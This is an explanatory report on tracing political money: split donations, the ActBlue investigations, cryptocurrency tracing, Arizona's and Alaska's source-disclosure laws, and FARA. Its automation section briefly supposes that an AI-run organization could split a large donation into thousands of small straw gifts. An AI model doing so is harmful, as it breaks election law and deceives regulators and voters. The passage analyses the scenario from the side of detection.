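Small-business groups objected that the Corporate Transparency Act made tens of millions of law-abiding owners file personal information to catch a small number of criminals, who could lie or ignore the law. An owner who deliberately failed to file risked daily fines and up to two years in prison. Opponents also feared that hackers would target a central database of home addresses and identity documents, and that the government would search it without suspicion of wrongdoing.

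Supporters answered that most companies would have little to do. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that a first report would cost a company with a simple structure about $85. A criminal who lied on the form would commit another offense and leave a false statement for prosecutors to use. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected constitutional objections to the act, holding that it is within Congress's power and does not on its face violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A request for Supreme Court review was still pending in August 2026.

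The burden argument is strongest for small businesses that have never interested an investigator, and it might have justified a higher threshold for reporting. It is a weaker reason for deleting the data, since those companies had already done the work of reporting it. Privacy is a better reason for deletion, because data that FinCEN no longer holds cannot leak from it.

Losing the register has a real but fairly narrow effect on tracing political money. The register recorded who owned a company, but the straw donor ban depends on whose money the company gave. In Michel's case, the register would have identified Michel but not the source of the money. Kao's executives could have listed their registered agent as the owner, but they would have had to lie to the Treasury.

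An investigator with a subpoena can still use bank records. Morrison Foerster notes that banks must identify the owners of a company that opens an account, although in February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the duty to repeat the check. D's bank records would show which bank sent F's $250,000, and that bank's records should show who owns F and where F's money came from. Investigators could have found the owner's name in the register before they had grounds to demand those records.

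## Detecting split payments and tracing cryptocurrency gifts

F's $250,000 at least appears in D's report as one large gift. If someone divided the money into small gifts under many other people's names, no single entry would look unusual, and D might not have to list some of the gifts. This would break the ban on straw donors, but an investigator would first have to notice the pattern. Cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, but the ledger does not name the payer.

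### Why some small gifts are public

D must itemize, or list individually, only the donors who pass the $200 threshold, but smaller gifts still count toward the total it reports. For a candidate's committee, the threshold applies to a whole election cycle instead of a calendar year (FEC, 2025).

Under the law, gifts from the same person count together. If a donor gives D $120 in March and $60 in June, D does not yet have to name the donor. Another $50 in September brings the total to $230, and D must then identify the donor and list the September gift. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, D must also list each later gift separately, unless it comes through payroll deduction.

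ActBlue, which serves Democrats, and WinRed, which serves Republicans, are online platforms that let a donor choose a candidate and then forward the money. The law treats them as conduits and requires them to report the original donor and intended recipient of each gift. The FEC traces this duty to 52 U.S.C. 30116(a)(8), which has no $200 threshold. According to ActBlue's *The Small-dollar Donor's Guide to FEC Filings*, the platform must itemize gifts of any size to a federal candidate or organization. A $25 gift through ActBlue therefore appears in the public record under the donor's name, while the same gift sent straight to a candidate usually does not.

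WinRed petitioned the FEC to end this difference by applying the $200 threshold to conduits, with support from the Institute for Free Speech (2023), which opposes many campaign finance rules. Colleen and Steve Oliver sued over the existing rule in Ohio in July 2024, and Tony McDonald sued in Texas in February 2025, all arguing that it is unconstitutional for gifts of up to $200. Their privacy argument is reasonable, since naming someone who gave $10 does little to prevent corruption. But the conduits' reports are the only public data in which outsiders can look for split gifts below the threshold. Conduits could report small donors to the FEC confidentially, which would protect privacy but leave detection to the agency.

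### Patterns that suggest split gifts

An investigator looks for gifts that seem to come from many people but may share a source. All the usual patterns also have innocent explanations.

| Pattern | Common innocent explanation | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching: unusually many donors total just under $200 | Suggested amounts, or donors who want privacy | Outsiders, for gifts through a conduit |
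| Many names give the same amounts at the same times | Monthly gifts, or replies to one fundraising email | Outsiders by date, the platform by the minute |
| Several names use one card | Couples and families | The platform and the card issuer |
| Many names share an address | Apartment buildings and retirement homes | Outsiders in part, the platform fully |
| A listed donor denies giving | A forgotten monthly gift, a spouse's payment or a shared name | Anyone who contacts the donor |

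Bunching is weak evidence by itself, because a person may legally give $200 of their own money and stop there to keep their name private. Bunching also means less when gifts go through a conduit, since staying under $200 does not keep a donor's name out of the conduit's reports.

A donor's denial of a recorded contribution is usually the best lead, because it comes from the person named in the record. The investigator can then ask for the donor's card statement. If the payment isn't on it, somebody else paid. If it is, the donor may have forgotten it, or somebody may have repaid the donor. Only bank records or testimony could establish repayment.

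### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 50,000 people each gave a committee $200 or less through a conduit last year. At similar committees, 0.4 percent of such donors have yearly totals from $190 to $200, so the investigator expects about 200 here but finds 290.

If donors decide independently, the count should typically vary by about the square root of 200, or 14. The excess of 90 is more than six times that, and the probability of so large a count by chance is below one in 100 million. A donation page that suggested $195 would be a good explanation, and the investigator should check for one before suspecting anybody.

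Even if straw giving accounted for the whole excess, it would involve only 90 of the 290 donors, or 31 percent, and there is no way to tell from the count which 90 they are.

Testing donors individually can flag far more honest donors than straw donors when straw donors are rare. Suppose a platform has 5 million donors, 500 of whom are straw donors, and uses a test that catches 80 percent of straw donors and wrongly flags one honest donor in 1,000. It will flag 400 straw donors and about 5,000 honest ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags will be correct.

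A second test can reduce false flags. Suppose the platform checks the flagged donors for shared cards, and this check keeps half of the straw donors but only one in 100 of the honest ones. That leaves 200 straw donors and 50 honest ones, so 80 percent of the remaining flags are correct, but the platform has now missed 300 of the 500 straw donors.

The improvement depends on the two tests wrongly flagging different donors. Couples who share a card may also give on the same day, and so fail both. If the second check left one in ten of the honest donors flagged instead, 500 would remain and only 29 percent of the flags would be correct. A flag can justify a phone call or a request for records, but not an accusation of a crime against a named person.

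### The investigations of ActBlue

ActBlue processed roughly $1.15 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The BL:UF's *Republicans Say ActBlue Covered Up Foreign Donations*. Republicans have been investigating it since 2023, when the Committee on House Administration began asking why it did not require the security code printed on donors' cards. The Washington Examiner's *ActBlue cofounder pleads the Fifth during House deposition* reports that ActBlue has since made the code mandatory. The code helps show that a donor has the card, but it does not show whose money will pay the bill.

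Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton made the most direct allegation of straw giving in October 2024, when he asked the Justice Department to consider charges over what his office called a pattern of straw donations through the platform. In March 2025, according to the Committee on House Administration, Republican chairmen asked the Treasury for suspicious activity reports, which banks file about payments that may involve crime. In April, President Trump signed a memo that led to a Justice Department investigation of straw donors and foreign money, the New York Post (2026) reported.

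The House committees' published findings mostly concern ActBlue's safeguards and foreign gifts. In April 2025, they reported that the platform had made its fraud rules "more lenient" twice in 2024, and cited a training guide that told new staff to "look for reasons to accept contributions". In a second report, summarized in the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Reveals Illicit Foreign Donations and Mass Resignations at ActBlue* (2026), they found that every member of the legal and compliance team had resigned, been fired or gone on extended leave by March 2025. The committees attributed this to ActBlue's "knowing and willful" acceptance of illegal foreign gifts and a cover-up. Five current or former employees invoked their right against self-incrimination 146 times, which neither confirms nor refutes the committees' explanation.

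ActBlue denies breaking the law and, according to The BL:UF, says its own forensic review undercuts a central Republican claim. Democrats call the investigations an attempt to damage the party's fundraising.

Paxton sued ActBlue in April 2026, while running for the Senate against James Talarico, a Democrat who raised money through the platform. According to a news report that the House Judiciary Committee republished, investigators in Paxton's office had donated under fake identities. That is good evidence that ActBlue's checks could fail, but it does not show how many real donors used false names. In June, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the suit, ruling that Paxton had filed it in retaliation for ActBlue's fundraising. The judge did not decide whether the platform had handled straw donations.

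The investigations have since lost momentum. *GOP Investigations of ActBlue Face Uncertain Future* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that Paxton's case closed on November 23, weeks after he lost to Talarico. Democrats will control the House committees from January. The Justice Department's criminal investigation remains open but has produced no charges, and President Trump's 180-day deadline for a report passed long ago. Missouri's attorney general opened a separate investigation in September.

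After three years, the evidence of weak checks at ActBlue is much stronger than the evidence of organized straw giving. Investigators could test the straw donor allegation by comparing card records with the names on the gifts and interviewing the listed donors. The Justice Department has the power to do both but has not published any results.

### What automation would change

The effect of automation on split giving is inferred here rather than drawn from documented cases. Dividing $1 million into $200 gifts takes 5,000 transactions. At three minutes each, a person would need 250 hours to enter them, while software could do it at very little cost. Labor would then no longer limit the size of a scheme, whether a person or an AI-run organization was behind it.

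Every gift would still need a name and a means of payment, so the platform and the card issuers would hold records of all 5,000. Automation also makes those records easier to check, because a platform can compare each new gift with every earlier one. Contacting donors and obtaining bank records would probably remain slow. A larger scheme would give investigators more patterns to find, but also many more leads to follow up.

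### What the FEC decided about bitcoin

In May 2014, the FEC considered a request from Make Your Laws PAC, a small committee, to accept up to $100 worth of bitcoin per donor per election. Donors would first have to give their name, address, occupation and employer, and affirm that they owned the bitcoin and were not foreign nationals. Each donor would then receive a bitcoin address for that single gift, so the PAC could match the payment to the person.

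The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2014-02* (2014), which the commissioners approved 6 to 0, treats bitcoins as "money or anything of value", so they count as contributions. A committee values them at the market price when it receives them and may hold them in a digital wallet until it sells them. The commissioners could not agree on whether a committee could spend donated bitcoins directly.

They also disagreed about the $100 limit. Roll Call's *FEC Clears Campaigns to Solicit Bitcoins* (2014) noted that it was not immediately clear whether the limit applied to anyone else. In *Advisory Opinion 2014-02*, Commissioners Ravel, Walther and Weintraub (2014) wrote in a separate statement that the limit was essential to their votes. They compared bitcoin to cash, which federal law limits to $100 per donor per election, because both are hard to trace. In 2013, the commission had declined to approve a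 request for larger gifts.

The FEC's current guidance does not mention a $100 limit. The FEC's *Bitcoin contributions* instructs committees to report unsold coins as both a receipt and a disbursement, so that the coins don't inflate their reported cash. The FEC's *Liquidating bitcoins* requires committees to sell coins and deposit the proceeds before spending the money. In practice, this requirement settles the question that divided the commissioners in 2014.

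These rules can make one gift look like two. In the FEC's example, John gives a committee 0.2 bitcoin worth $100, and the committee later sells it to Jane for $2,500. Jane counts as a $2,500 contributor because the committee knows who she is. If the committee had sold the bitcoin on an exchange to an unknown buyer, it would have listed the exchange under "other receipts". In both cases a note links the sale to John's gift, so an investigator should read the notes before adding up the entries.

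California's campaign finance agency, the FPPC, lets committees accept cryptocurrency only through a payment processor. Washington State limits cryptocurrency gifts to $100 and requires committees to convert them to dollars within five business days, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Cryptocurrency Contributions to Political Committees*.

### Following coins on the ledger

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, is a permanent public list of every transaction. It shows the amount, the time and the addresses that sent and received the coins. An address is a string of characters that works somewhat like an account number, but one person can have any number of them, and the ledger does not record who owns each one.

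Address clustering is a way to infer which addresses belong to the same owner. Suppose a donor has 5 bitcoin at one address and 3 at another, and sends 7 to D. Ignoring fees, the ledger shows two inputs, of 5 and 3, and two outputs, of 7 and 1.

1. The investigator assumes that one owner controls both input addresses, because spending the coins normally requires the private key for each.
2. One output is probably change. Bitcoin requires a transaction to spend the whole amount received in an earlier payment, so the surplus returns to the sender, often at a new address.
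3. The investigator must decide which output is the change. If D reported a gift of 7 bitcoin that day, the answer is the output of 1, and its address joins the donor's cluster.
4. The investigator repeats this with the cluster's other transactions, where usually no campaign report shows which output was the payment.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) tries to explain why the first assumption works so well. The assumption fails when several people combine their payments into one transaction, which wrongly puts them all in one cluster. Identifying change is less reliable, because the ledger does not mark it. If the investigator had picked the output of 7 as the change, D and any addresses linked to it would have joined the donor's cluster, so one wrong guess can merge many unrelated people.

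It is hard to know how often this happens. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) identified a lack of transactions with known change as a major obstacle to measuring accuracy. A cluster is therefore an estimate of common ownership, and its reliability may vary from case to case.

The name behind even a perfect cluster must come from outside the ledger, for example when a person publishes an address or an exchange identifies a customer. American exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for dollars, generally must verify their customers' identities under anti-money-laundering rules. If the donor's coins came from an exchange, the ledger may lead the investigator to that exchange, whose records should show which customer withdrew them. The public cannot see those records, but investigators with a subpoena can demand them. Exchanges also pool customers' coins, so an investigator usually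 cannot follow the trail through an exchange without its help. If the customer is a shell company such as F, the investigator must still find its owner.

Ravel and colleagues called bitcoins "ultimately untraceable". This was too strong, because bitcoin, unlike cash, leaves a public record each time it changes hands. Once an investigator connects one address to a person, they may be able to trace years of earlier payments. The commissioners were right, however, that a committee cannot identify a donor from the payment alone. It has to ask the donor, who could lie.

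### Coins from donors and dollars from crypto companies

Most of the cryptocurrency industry's election money can be traced through FEC reports, without blockchain analysis. The industry's largest super PAC, Fairshake, files reports that list donors such as the exchange Coinbase. Fairshake passes money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs and Protect Progress, whose reports list Fairshake as a donor.

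In August 2025, Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run the exchange Gemini, gave 188.4547 bitcoin to another super PAC, the Digital Freedom Fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bitcoin Slump Cuts Millions From Winklevoss Super-PAC Donation* (2026). At about $114,000 each, the coins were worth roughly $21.5 million. The super PAC still held them on December 31, after the price had fallen, so the value in its report was higher than what they would then have sold for. The public knows who gave the coins because the super PAC named the brothers in its filing. If they sent the coins in one transfer, an amount that precise should also be easy to find on the ledger.

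| What the figure counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin given to the Digital Freedom Fund | About $21.5 million when given | August 2025 |
| Contributions from crypto companies | $206 million | Through June 2026 |
| Election spending by crypto super PACs | About $170 million | Through early November 2026 |

The second figure comes from the consumer group Public Citizen, as reported in *Crypto firms pour $206 million into 2026 US election cycle* (Roy, 2026). It covers companies' gifts to all super PACs and similar committees, not just those focused on crypto. *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026), which Public Citizen published in June when the total was $189 million, reports that $56.2 million had gone to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

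The spending figure comes from *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which reported that the industry's PACs had roughly $260 million available. PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* gives a similar total of $168.1 million through November 11, including $9.0 million from the Digital Freedom Fund. Adding the three amounts in the table would count some money twice, because the gifts in the first two rows paid for some of the spending in the third.

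Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that Public Citizen later counted $737 million in contributions from all corporations, including $391 million from crypto, online betting and Big Tech companies. These totals include only contributions that super PACs and similar committees reported to the FEC, so they would omit any money that crypto companies gave through nonprofits such as C. The phrase "massive influx of dark money", which Public Citizen's co-president Lisa Gilbert used in the group's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), therefore does not fit the money it counted.

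## Laws that require the original source or principal to be named

A trace of D's money usually ends at B or C because no federal law makes them publicly identify the companies that supplied it. Some states require disclosure of the original source of money spent on their own elections, however many organizations it passed through. Arizona's Proposition 211, which 72 percent of voters approved in 2022, is a detailed example. The federal Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work at a foreign principal's direction or request to name that principal, even if the principal did not pay them.

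### How Proposition 211 works

The law covers groups that use other people's donations for "campaign media spending". Campaign Legal Center's *Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act to End Secret Spending* (2022) explains that this includes ads that promote or attack a candidate within six months of the election, even if they do not ask for a vote. C's ad about the electric bill would therefore count if it attacked a candidate for governor during that period. The equivalent federal window opens 60 days before a general election.

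The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. A group becomes a "covered person" when it spends more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide races, or more than $25,000 in other races, during a two-year election cycle.
2. Before using a donation for campaign media, the group must tell the donor that it may do so and that it may have to disclose the donor's name. The donor has 21 days to opt out. The group must wait out the 21 days unless the donor consents in writing sooner.
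3. If the group asks in writing, a donor of more than $5,000 must identify everyone who supplied more than $2,500 of that money, and any intermediaries.
4. The group reports each original source of more than $5,000, and each intermediary that passed on more than $5,000.
5. The group's ads must name its three largest original sources.

An original source is someone who supplies "original monies", meaning an individual's personal money or an organization's business income. A nonprofit that passes on a grant is an intermediary. Under the law, business income includes membership dues of up to $5,000 a year from one person, so a trade association can treat dues within that limit as its own money but must trace larger dues to the member.

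A company that buys ads with its own business income does not have to file a report under Proposition 211, because the payer and the source are the same. The law also exempts candidates' committees, as well as political committees and parties that accept no more than $20,000 from any one donor.

The Citizens Clean Elections Commission, a state agency, enforces the law. It can demand a group's records for five years and impose a penalty of up to three times the amount the group failed to disclose. Any Arizona voter can file a complaint and sue the commission if it dismisses the complaint or takes no substantive action within 90 days.

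### Company A's money in an Arizona race

Suppose D spends C's $500,000 on ads against a candidate for governor of Arizona instead of against a U.S. senator. D has taken more than $20,000 from one donor and spent more than $50,000, so it must report. It notifies C and asks where the money came from. C answers that all of it came from B's grant, and B then has to identify whose dues funded the grant.

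If B divides the $500,000 among its members in proportion to the $10 million they paid in dues, A's share is $50,000. Any member that paid more than $100,000 in dues would have a share above $5,000, so D might have to name many companies. If A instead paid its $1 million as a special assessment for this campaign, D would report A as the source of the full $500,000. In both cases D would also report B and C as intermediaries, so a voter could see the whole chain in one filing.

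This works only if someone notifies A. The law requires D to notify its donors but does not make clear who must notify companies further back. The commission has advised that a donor such as C need not pass the notice to its own donors unless C is a covered person. In June 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court ruled that the law does not allow disclosure of donors who never had a chance to opt out.

| What happens to A | Can D spend A's money on the ads? | Would D's report name A? |
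|---|---|---|
| A receives notice and does not opt out | Yes, after 21 days or once A consents | Yes, if its share exceeds $5,000 |
| A receives notice and opts out | No | No |
| Nobody notifies A | Unclear | No |

The third row leaves a serious gap, because an association that wants to protect its members has a reason not to notify them. The court left the details to future cases or to the commission. The commission could close the gap by requiring intermediaries to pass the notice on and barring D from using the money until they do.

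The opt-out in the second row hinders the campaign less than it appears to, because if A opts out, B can still pay for the grant with other members' dues. D's report would then correctly leave out A.

### Alaska's true source rule

Alaskans approved a similar law in 2020. It defines a "true source" as a person or organization whose contribution comes from wages, investment income, inheritance or the sale of goods or services. An organization that raised the money through donations or dues is only an intermediary. However, a membership organization is the true source of dues and contributions below $2,000 per person a year. B would therefore have to name A rather than itself as the source, as in Arizona.

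Alaska also requires donors to report. Anyone who gives more than $2,000 in a year to a group that makes independent expenditures in a state candidate's race must report the gift and its true source within 24 hours. The recipient group must report it too. An investigator can compare the two reports and treat a missing report or a discrepancy as a lead.

Donors challenged this double reporting and the requirement to name major donors on ads. In *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block either rule while the case continued. It held that the trial judge could reasonably find both rules narrowly tailored to give voters accurate information in real time. According to Courthouse News, Chief Judge Mary Murguia wrote that the donors were unlikely to succeed on their First Amendment claims. A partial dissent argued that making individual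 donors repeat information the recipient already reports was too great a burden for the benefit. That objection has some force for a person who gives $2,500 of their own money, but less for a nonprofit that passes on $1 million, since it may be the only one that knows where the money came from.

The Alaska rule did not apply when Alaska Headwaters, a ten-day-old nonprofit, gave $1.4 million to a super PAC in the 2026 Senate race, because federal law governs disclosure in federal elections. If the super PAC had been supporting a candidate for governor, Alaska Headwaters would have had to report the true source of the money within a day.

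Other places require less tracing or use different triggers.

| Place | Main requirement | Result in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ads name a committee's top three donors of $5,000 or more, and the top two donors to any of those three that is itself a committee | Ninth Circuit refused to block it in 2023 |
| New Mexico | A group that mentions a candidate in ads shortly before an election discloses its donors, who may opt out of funding such ads | Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2025 |
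| Rhode Island | A group reports donors above $1,000 and names its top five on ads; donors may opt out | First Circuit upheld it in 2021 |

San Francisco's rule can put nine names on one ad, but it traces money only one step past the direct donors. If D's largest donor were a committee, viewers would see who funded that committee, but not who funded its donors. Courthouse News reported that the court hearing a challenge to the rule thought any harm to the challengers' rights would be modest.

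### Donor privacy after *Bonta*

The constitutional case against these laws starts with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded the civil rights group's membership list during the fight over segregation, when members could lose their jobs or be put in danger if their names became known. The Supreme Court held that the state had not justified the deterrent effect of disclosure on people's freedom to associate.

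*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection. California required charities that raised money in the state to submit the donor lists from their federal tax returns, which covered people who gave $5,000 or more, according to *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Becerra (Harris)*, the privacy group EPIC's account of an earlier stage of the case. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential and said it needed them to police fraud, but it had rarely used them to start investigations. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for all charities. It held that a compelled disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to an important government interest, even if less intrusive rules would serve that interest slightly less well.

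In *Bonta*, which did not concern elections, the Supreme Court cited with approval its earlier decisions upholding campaign disclosure. The dispute since then has been over how closely a disclosure law must connect the donor to the ad.

Opponents of these laws argue in Upper Midwest Law Center and Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Brief for Amici Curiae Upper Midwest Law Center* (2026) that courts have made two mistakes since *Bonta*. The brief supports a petition asking the Supreme Court to review another Alaska disclosure case. First, they argue, courts treat a donor to an organization as a funder of its ads, even if the donor gave to a group that gave to another group and never heard of the ad. They contend that naming that donor misinforms voters and makes no more sense than naming the ad's graphic designer. Second, they argue, courts call a law narrowly tailored just because it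 affects few people. In their view, the government must still explain why it singled those people out, as it would if a law applied only to redheads.

The dissenting justices in the Arizona case gave an example of the first problem. A woman gives her church $5,100 over a year. The church passes the money to a social justice group, which passes it to an immigrant relief group. A fourth organization then spends it on ads to stop local police from working with federal immigration officers. She might support those officers, yet a voter would see her name, address and employer in a report on the ads.

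In *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled for a gun rights group that kept all donations in one general fund and could not tell which ones "related to" its ads. An earmarking rule would avoid this problem by naming only donors who directed their money toward election ads. The court suggested earmarking as one way to write a narrower law but did not require it.

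An earmarking rule protects the churchgoer, but it also lets sophisticated donors stay anonymous by not mentioning particular ads, as the Crossroads GPS case showed. Campaign Legal Center quotes a 2001 Supreme Court opinion that such a rule would catch "only the most clumsy attempts" to pass money through an intermediary. Arizona's opt-out is a reasonable compromise because it gives donors a choice but doesn't let them stay anonymous by saying nothing. However, it protects the churchgoer and exposes A only if they receive notice.

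### What the Arizona Supreme Court decided

Two conservative nonprofits, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, sued with two anonymous donors under the state constitution, which says every person "may freely speak, write, and publish on all subjects". A trial court dismissed the suit before anyone had gathered evidence. On June 29, 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court upheld most of that dismissal, 4 to 3.

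Chief Justice Ann Timmer's majority opinion adopted its own test instead of the federal standard. Challengers to an election disclosure law must first point to a concrete burden, such as a credible risk of threats. The state must then show that the law meaningfully furthers election integrity or transparency and does not unreasonably burden speech.

The majority found the benefit easy to establish. Arizona already required political committees to report their funding in 1901, before it became a state. Its constitution required the first legislature to publicize campaign contributions, and a 1917 law required people who paid for ads about ballot measures to identify themselves. The dissent replied that the constitutional provision covered only candidates and campaign committees, so it could not justify making independent nonprofits disclose their donors. The majority answered that requiring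 lawmakers to publicize some contributions does not forbid them from publicizing others. This is the better reading of the provision, but the history shows less clearly whether Arizonans in 1911 would have accepted tracing money through several organizations.

The challengers had described harm only to themselves, but to strike down the whole law, they needed to show that it was unconstitutional in a substantial share of cases. Timmer noted that many Arizona campaigns concern routine matters such as bonds and budgets, and that donors to those campaigns have little reason to fear retaliation.

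The dissent also attacked the 21-day wait. If C gave D money on October 20 for an election on November 3, the wait would end a week after the vote. The majority pointed out that C could consent when it gave the money. That answers the objection for direct donors, but a spender may struggle to get consent in time from people whose money passed through several organizations first.

The court revived one claim, that the law is unconstitutional as applied to these plaintiffs, and all seven justices agreed that it should proceed. The Center for Arizona Policy had received messages such as "Sooner or later, you will die", and someone had vandalized a Free Enterprise Club employee's car. The majority noted that the groups had not alleged harassment of their donors, and that their affiliated political committees had named donors without apparent trouble. It still considered the allegations enough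 at this stage, because the public could not previously see who funded the nonprofits' ads.

Proposition 211 allows a donor's name to be withheld only if another law or a court order protects it, or if disclosure would create a serious risk of physical harm. The exception the U.S. Supreme Court recognizes also covers harassment and reprisals. If the plaintiffs win on this claim, groups that work on subjects such as abortion may be able to keep some donors' names private. A company that funds ads about electricity rates would find it much harder to show a similar danger.

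Both sides claimed success. The court's own summary (Arizona Supreme Court, 2026) emphasized that the law may remain in place. In *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed*, the challengers' law firm, Holtzman Vogel, called the ruling a landmark for free speech. The dissent argued that the majority had weakened free speech by suggesting that Arizona's constitution sometimes protects it less than the First Amendment does.

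### The Ninth Circuit and the remaining suits

Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, brought the federal challenge to Arizona's 2022 law with its affiliated foundation, which won *Bonta*. Judge Roslyn Silver dismissed the challenge in March 2024. According to KJZZ's *2022 Arizona 'dark money' law survives 1st federal court challenge* (2024), she wrote that funders often avoid meaningful disclosure by passing money through committees with obscure names.

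The Ninth Circuit rejected the group's First Amendment claims on September 30, 2026 (News From The States, *Arizona's voter-approved dark money law defeats First Amendment challenge in appellate ruling*, 2026). The ruling is consistent with the court's decisions on Alaska and San Francisco, which accepted that voters benefit from learning who is behind a committee's name. Together, the Arizona rulings make it much harder to argue that tracing money through intermediaries is always unconstitutional, though particular donors may still be able to challenge the law.

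In a third suit, the leaders of Arizona's legislature argue that Proposition 211 takes away some of the legislature's lawmaking power, and in September 2025 the state supreme court allowed them to sue without deciding whether they were right (KJZZ, 2025). Campaign Legal Center, which helped defend the law, acknowledged after the Ninth Circuit's ruling that other challenges remained.

### Compliance and spending that may have moved

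The Arizona Supreme Court looked at the state's online disclosure records in March 2026 and observed that donors continued to make significant gifts. This is some evidence against the fear that disclosure would greatly reduce political giving. The records are of little use for measuring compliance, because they don't show who failed to file a report. They also don't show whether the named sources are the true ones, since a spender may rely on what its donors say unless it has reason to doubt them.

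Donors who want to stay anonymous can lawfully shift their spending to ads that attack a candidate more than six months before the election without asking for a vote. They can also shift it to lobbying or to groups active in federal races, which the state law, Proposition 211, does not cover. Splitting a campaign among several small groups to stay under $50,000 is riskier because the law bans transactions structured to evade it.

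A good test would compare spending in Arizona before and after the law with spending in similar states. It would include federal races and issue ads, because a fall in nonprofits' reported spending could mean only that the same donors had moved their money there. An audit could measure compliance more directly by choosing large ad purchases from broadcasters' files, finding the matching reports and checking the named sources against bank records. The commission has the power to demand those records from spenders and their donors.

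### How the Foreign Agents Registration Act follows control

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, mainly in response to Nazi propaganda. The law covers anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work in the United States, including political activities, public relations and fundraising. Foreign principals include companies and individuals as well as governments. Political activities include trying to change public opinion on American policy, so FARA covers publicity campaigns that the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not.

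"Request" is the most contested word in the test. In *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), the federal appeals court in New York described it as "somewhere between a command and a plea". A general appeal to the public for support does not make everyone who responds an agent, but asking a particular group to take a particular action is much more likely to make that group one, even without a contract or payment.

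FARA can also apply to people who deal with a foreign principal only through an intermediary. A person can be an agent by acting at the request of someone whose activities a foreign principal directs or mostly finances. If a foreign ministry paid an American nonprofit to run a campaign and the nonprofit asked a consultant to carry it out, the consultant could be the ministry's agent even if the two had never spoken.

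An agent of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to act. The filing names the principal, describes the work and includes any written agreement. Every six months the agent reports its activities, the money it received and spent for the principal, and its political contributions. It must also label the material it distributes and file copies within 48 hours. The department publishes these records online. They reveal far more than domestic lobbying reports, which do not have to include the contract.

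Many people who work for foreign clients never file reports under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. An agent of a foreign company or individual can instead register as a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which is simpler. A foreign electricity company's lobbyist could therefore file only the ordinary quarterly lobbying reports. The lobbying exemption is not available when a foreign government or political party is the client or the main beneficiary. Another exemption covers private commercial activity.

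### Why a finished campaign can go unreported

The Justice Department sued the casino developer Steve Wynn in 2022 to make him register as an agent of China. It alleged that in 2017 he had passed on to President Trump a Chinese official's request that the United States remove a Chinese businessman who had sought asylum. Wynn denied acting as China's agent.

In *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that the Justice Department could not make Steve Wynn register as a foreign agent even if its allegations were true. Under the court's 1987 precedent, the duty to file ends when the agent stops working for the principal, and Wynn's alleged work had ended in 2017. The ruling makes a short campaign easy to hide, since an agent who finishes before the department sues in that circuit may never have to file. Prosecutors can still charge a former agent with a crime, but they must generally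 do so within five years and prove that the violation was willful.

In a memo on February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" by foreign governments, and told the Justice Department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, rules and guidance. That August, prosecutors moved to drop two charges that Representative Henry Cuellar had illegally acted as a foreign agent, while keeping bribery charges. President Trump pardoned him in December 2025, before trial.

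The memo's position is defensible, because "request" is a broad word and the threat of prison could deter Americans from working with foreign charities or businesses on lawful causes. But after *Wynn*, civil enforcement is a poor substitute for prosecution, because in Washington the government can use it only while the agent's relationship with the foreign client continues. A consultant who completed a one-month publicity campaign for a foreign government would have little reason to fear prosecution or a civil suit.

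The Justice Department proposed new FARA regulations in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. They would narrow the commercial exemption when work mainly serves a foreign government's political interests and update the labeling rules for online material. No regulation could overturn the court's interpretation of when the statutory duty ends.

### What each model would reveal about B, C and D

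FARA does not apply to the main example because every organization in it is American. But Congress could in principle write a similar law for domestic principals, or a federal version of Proposition 211. These two laws would often require the disclosure of different names. The table assumes that members receive notice and do not opt out, and that B divides ordinary dues proportionally.

| What happened | Named under a rule like Arizona's | Named under a rule like FARA |
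|---|---|---|
| A pays ordinary dues, and B plans the campaign and asks C to run it | A for $50,000, other large members, B and C | B as C's principal, but not A |
| A pays a $1 million special assessment and asks B for the campaign | A for $500,000, B and C | A as B's principal, with the terms they agreed on |
| A asks B for the campaign, but B pays for it entirely with other members' dues | The other large members, B and C, but not A | A as B's principal |
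| B gives C an unrestricted grant, and C chooses the candidate | A for $50,000, other large members, B and C | Possibly nobody |

The Arizona model works better for finding the original source, and investigators can check its reports against bank transfers. But a long list of members can mislead voters about who wanted the ads. In the third row, the report would name companies that may have known nothing about the campaign and omit the one that asked for it.

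A control rule would reveal that company, but it is much harder to enforce. Payments leave bank records, whereas A could make its request by phone. A's executive could also sit on B's board and vote for the campaign without making a request on A's behalf. Regulators would need messages or testimony to learn what happened, and an organization that wanted to hide its principal could deny having one.

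Treating anyone who acts on a specific request as an agent would also burden ordinary political cooperation. Advocacy groups constantly ask each other to sign letters, share research and join campaigns, so B and C might each have to register as the other's agent over a single bill. Courts have accepted FARA partly because of the government's interest in exposing foreign influence, and they would probably demand a narrower law for Americans working together on domestic politics.

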